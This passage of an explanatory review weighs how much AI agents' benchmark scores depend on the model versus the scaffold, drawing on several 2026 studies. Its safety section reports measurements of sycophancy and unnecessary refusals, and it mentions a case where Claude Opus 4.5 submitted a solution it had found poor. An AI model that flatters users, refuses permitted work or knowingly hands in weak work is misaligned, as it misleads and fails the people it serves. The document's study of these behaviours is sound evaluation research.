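The researchers chose these models because they were nearly tied on a public coding leaderboard, with scores from 44.6 to 45.4. They deliberately chose unequal scaffolds. The minimal one never shortened its history or retried a failed command, while the full one checked every step and could return to an earlier state. The researchers limit their claim to long tasks and models of comparable ability, and they don't present the ratio of 7.8 as universal.

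Zhang and colleagues also collected cases from public leaderboards. On a small set of coding problems, GPT-5 solved 46% in one scaffold and 12% in another. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Six leading models in the standard scaffold scored within only 4.9 points of each other.

*DeltaScience* (2026) reports a similar result on 65 scientific tasks, such as reconstructing the boundary of a fusion plasma from magnetic measurements. Eleven agents attempted each task five times. The model HY4 scored 38.3 out of 100 with the DSH scaffold and 27.3 with the CodeBuddy scaffold, a difference of 11.0 points (95% interval 6.7 to 15.4). More runs timed out with CodeBuddy, but DSH was still 8.6 points ahead among runs that finished.

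Changing the model made about half as much difference. HY4 beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 6.0 points in DSH and its smaller version, HY4 Flash, by 5.1 points in CodeBuddy.

These swaps are too few to make a crossed design. HY4 was the only model that ran in two scaffolds, and the researchers compared it with models not far below it, although the 11 agents' scores ranged from 19.8 to 61.3. The two best agents used GPT-6.2 models in Codex, and no other model ran in that scaffold, so the data can't show how much of their lead came from it.

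### Evidence that the model matters more

Leaderboards cover many more models, but each team chooses its own scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analyzed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified with a method from educational testing. The method treats agents as test takers and tasks as questions of varying difficulty, then splits each agent's ability into parts due to the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing of the two.

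The model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing of the two for 5%. These shares come from the 35 runs in which each model appears in at least two scaffolds and each scaffold with at least two models. Those runs cover only ten models and ten scaffolds, so the intervals are wide: 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the scaffold and 2% to 14% for the pairing.

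For all 166 runs, the model's share was only 53%, with 38% for the scaffold and 9% for the pair. This estimate is much less trustworthy because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold each. If a company enters one model in its own private scaffold and scores well, the data can't show how much of the score is due to each, so the method divides the credit mostly according to its built-in assumptions.

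The model's share also rose among the crossing runs because the estimated variance between models was about three times as large in those runs (5.11, against 1.66 for all runs). The variance between scaffolds was only somewhat smaller (0.85, against 1.19). The ten models that cross may simply be an unusually varied group.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 allows a firmer estimate because 29 of its 55 models appear in more than one scaffold. Across all 143 runs, Bulut attributes 88% of the variance in scores to the model (interval 82% to 93%), 8% to the scaffold and 4% to the specific pairing of the two. In the subset of runs where models and scaffolds are crossed, the shares are 91%, 5% and 4%.

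Bulut also removed each Terminal-Bench run in turn and predicted its score from the rest. When the model and the scaffold had both appeared in other runs, the prediction was off by 4.1 points on average. A prediction based only on the average of the same model's other runs was off by 4.9 points, so knowing the scaffold helped only a little. In a similar test on SWE-bench Verified, it didn't help at all.

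None of this establishes what causes high scores, because teams often choose a model and a scaffold to suit each other, and the share attributed to the pairing also includes chance and unrecorded differences between versions.

METR, an independent organization that tests AI agents, made a more controlled comparison. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when an agent has a 50% chance of completing it. In February 2026, METR compared two of its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which their makers have tuned for their own models. Both products also include instructions for the agent to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

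Neither Claude Code nor Codex had a clear advantage over the scaffold it was compared with. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's plain agent loop in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results, practically a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe, a scaffold that proposes and rates several actions at each step, in only 14.5% of resamplings. METR considers neither difference statistically significant.

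The to-do list may even have done harm in one case, where Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. But METR's tests may underrate Claude Code and Codex, which are designed for a person to check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering more help, although there was no user to respond.

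In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) reran the same model in the same scaffold, a control that most comparisons lack. They tested seven models, from the small Qwen3.6 35B to Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13%, and rerunning the same scaffold changed just as many.

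No scaffold was consistently best, but a few pairs of model and scaffold stood out. On a larger set of problems, Qwen3.8 27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. Many of its replies in OpenCode hit the output limit, and OpenCode did not let it continue them. On the hardest problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

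Liu and Han also cite Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark on which scores differed by up to 4.9 points across five scaffolds using the same model, and by up to 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold. Most of those figures come from single runs.

Scaffolds can differ far more in input token use than in success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 52.1% of Terminal-Bench tasks in one scaffold and 57.8% in another. The scaffold with the lower score used 65 times as many input tokens.

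The scaffold may also affect how consistently a model performs. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models on AI research tasks, with three attempts at each. Changing the scaffold moved a model's best result by at most 0.035, but raised the average result of Kimi K2.7 Code by up to 0.055. The ranking of the three models did not change. The difference between 0.035 and 0.055 is small, but a higher average with a similar best result would mean fewer bad runs.

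### Why the shares disagree

The shares depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers include, so these results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose we add a much weaker model D to the invented table, with scores of 9, 14 and 19. The scaffolds still shift every model's score by −5, 0 and +5 points, but the variance between models rises from 2.7 to about 171, and the model's share rises from 14% to about 91%.

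A faulty scaffold would instead make scaffolding seem to matter more than it does. Liu and Han describe a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. If the lower score had gone into a variance calculation, the scaffold would have looked very important only because its connection was incomplete, which is irrelevant to anyone choosing between finished products.

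How much of the variation in agents' scores comes from the model and how much from the scaffold can depend on which models are tested. In a medical study, Wang and colleagues ran five open models in five scaffolds, three times each, on 107 tasks. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, the particular pairing of the two for 12% and run-to-run chance for 18%. For questions about long patient histories, changing the scaffold produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model. When only three of the five models were included, it produced 1.45 times as much.

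The table compares the shares in percent. The shares for Zhang and colleagues and for Liu and Han are calculated from their published scores. The combination's share includes some chance variation in every row except the medical one.

| Study | Models and scaffolds | Model | Scaffold | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 similar models, 3 unequal scaffolds | 3 | 88 | 9 |
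| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified | 10 and 10, not all pairs | 81 | 14 | 5 |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 55 and 45, not all pairs | 88 | 8 | 4 |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 and 5 | 58 | 12 | 12 |
| Liu and Han, hardest problems | 7 varied models, 3 finished products | 96 | under 1 | 4 |
| Liu and Han, same problems | The 3 models with the closest averages | 32 | 1 | 67 |

The last two rows suggest that comparing closely matched models isn't enough to give the scaffold a large share. When only the three closest models remain, the model's share drops to about a third, but almost all of what it loses goes to the combination of model and scaffold and to chance. The scaffolds here are all finished products, and none is much better than the others overall. Zhang and colleagues got a large scaffold share by comparing similar models in scaffolds of very different quality.

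Which figure is useful depends on the decision. A developer who has narrowed the choice to similar leading models may gain more from improving a crude scaffold than from switching models, but one who wants to replace a leading model with a small, cheap one should expect the model to matter a great deal.

### Would a ranking of models survive a change of scaffold?

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a ranking depends on the test conditions. Its coefficient runs from 0, when differences in score come entirely from those conditions, to 1, when the differences would persist under new ones. For rankings of complete agents, the coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 on nine benchmarks. For rankings of the models inside them, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841.

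Adding tasks can't close this gap. With an unlimited number of tasks and *n* scaffolds, the coefficient for ranking models approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{combination}}/n}$$

where each *σ*² is a variance. The scaffold's own variance is absent because a scaffold that helps every model equally leaves their order alone. The combination effects remain, and only testing in more scaffolds averages them out. In these data, even an infinite number of tasks would have raised the coefficient by at most 0.10.

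Agreement between the same models' rankings under two scaffolds varied widely. It was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of scientific programming, and 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the interval for the 0.151 estimate runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Still, they suggest that Bulut's small pair effects on coding tasks may not carry over to other tasks.

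Hardy and colleagues also analyzed data from *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a collection of agent benchmarks. In that paper's own analysis, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times as wide as the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. The collection has nine models but only four scaffolds. A larger group usually has a wider range, but this would explain only a small part of the difference.

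Rankings also changed in a small test on τ-bench. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark. Changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by up to 26.7 percentage points. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. The scaffold accounted for 2.9% of the variation in individual outcomes and the model for 0.8%, while most of the rest came from the tasks and from chance. But each model and scaffold pair tried 15 tasks once each, so 26.7 points is a difference of four tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

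The same paper describes an extreme case in which the score didn't depend on the model. In ComtradeBench, an agent has to download trade records page by page, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit the result. The original scaffold did all of this in code, and all seven models tested, from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5, submitted the same correct data. When the models had to do the work themselves, four still got a perfect score, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 out of 1, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero.

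The original scaffold made success independent of the model, consistent with the strong version, but only by leaving the model almost nothing to do. This can work for jobs that a programmer can specify completely in advance. MAKER, the Towers of Hanoi scaffold, left its model slightly more to do and still required a minimum accuracy from it.

### Do safety scores carry over?

Developers usually measure a model's safety by asking it questions directly, then sell it for use inside agents. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether the resulting scores still apply there. Six models answered questions both on their own and in three scaffolds, producing about 60,000 scored responses. The questions measured social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion.

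Two of the scaffolds each lowered the average share of safe responses by only 0.8 percentage points, from 75.9%. One let the model reason in steps with simple tools, and the other added a critic that reviewed the answer. With the tools, the six models ranked in the same order except that Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2 swapped places. With the critic, the four lowest-scoring models ended up within two points of one another, in a different order.

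A third scaffold, called map-reduce, lowered the average by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate copy of the model and combines the answers. Most copies never saw the multiple-choice options, so they were answering a different kind of question. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions could change a score by about 5 to 20 points, although the two formats also required different scoring methods. The drop may therefore come largely from how the scaffold changed the test.

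Averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8. Overall, the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in responses, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The 0.5% isn't comparable with Bulut's 14% because it is a share of the variation in single answers, which depend heavily on the question.

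Bare-model scores therefore predicted average safety fairly well in scaffolds that gave the model the whole question, but poorly in the one that broke it up. All of these tests used short questions, so they don't measure whether an agent that behaves safely at the start of a long task still does so after hundreds of steps.

### Memory is only one difference between scaffolds

Two scaffolds can score differently for reasons unrelated to memory. In the grid from Zhang and colleagues, the improved scaffold summarized old steps and searched them, but it also offered fewer tools, retried failed commands and gave clearer explanations of errors. About half of the total gain came with the full scaffold, which added checks and ways to recover but kept the same method of summarizing and searching, so the agent's access to its history was essentially unchanged.

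Claude Code automatically summarizes a long history, while mini-SWE-agent has no such feature and stops when the context window is full. Yet Liu and Han found an average difference of only 0.2 points between their scores across four models, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Summaries apparently made little difference to success on these problems.

Wang and colleagues found that, at the models' normal window sizes, their scaffolds summarized anything in only 2% to 5% of runs, so summarization can explain very little of the difference between scaffolds. For clinical calculations and questions about patient histories, the scaffolds differed mainly in whether the agent delivered an answer at all. The share of runs with an answer varied by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds. On the questions that agents answered in every scaffold, scores usually varied by only 2 to 6 points.

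Memory mattered much more when context was limited. The researchers built a scaffold with removable parts and limited each prompt to about 65,000 tokens. Removing summaries cut Qwen3.6 35B's success rate on web browser tasks from 44% to 5%, because in 67 of 72 runs its history no longer fit in the prompt. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) used a window of about 20,000 tokens and found that a scaffold that shortened old tool outputs and responded to stalled work raised the number of coding problems solved from 43 to 72 out of 169.

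With all five medical scaffolds, agents answered fewer questions correctly when the relevant evidence was further back in the patient's history, even though the whole history was available in files.

A large share for the model is just as hard to interpret, because a crossed design counts a stronger model's knowledge, coding skill, tool use and state tracking as a single effect. The correlations between bare-model tests and tool use don't separate these abilities either.

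The failures in *DeltaScience* suggest that much of a model's advantage may come from abilities other than memory. Of the runs that scored zero, 68.4% had finished the work but failed the scientific check, for instance because the result broke a conservation law or the calculation had not converged. Another 28.2% ran out of time, often while repeating an unproductive search. Some of these errors may have begun with a lost or outdated value, but a model with better scientific judgment could avoid many of them even if its working memory were the same.
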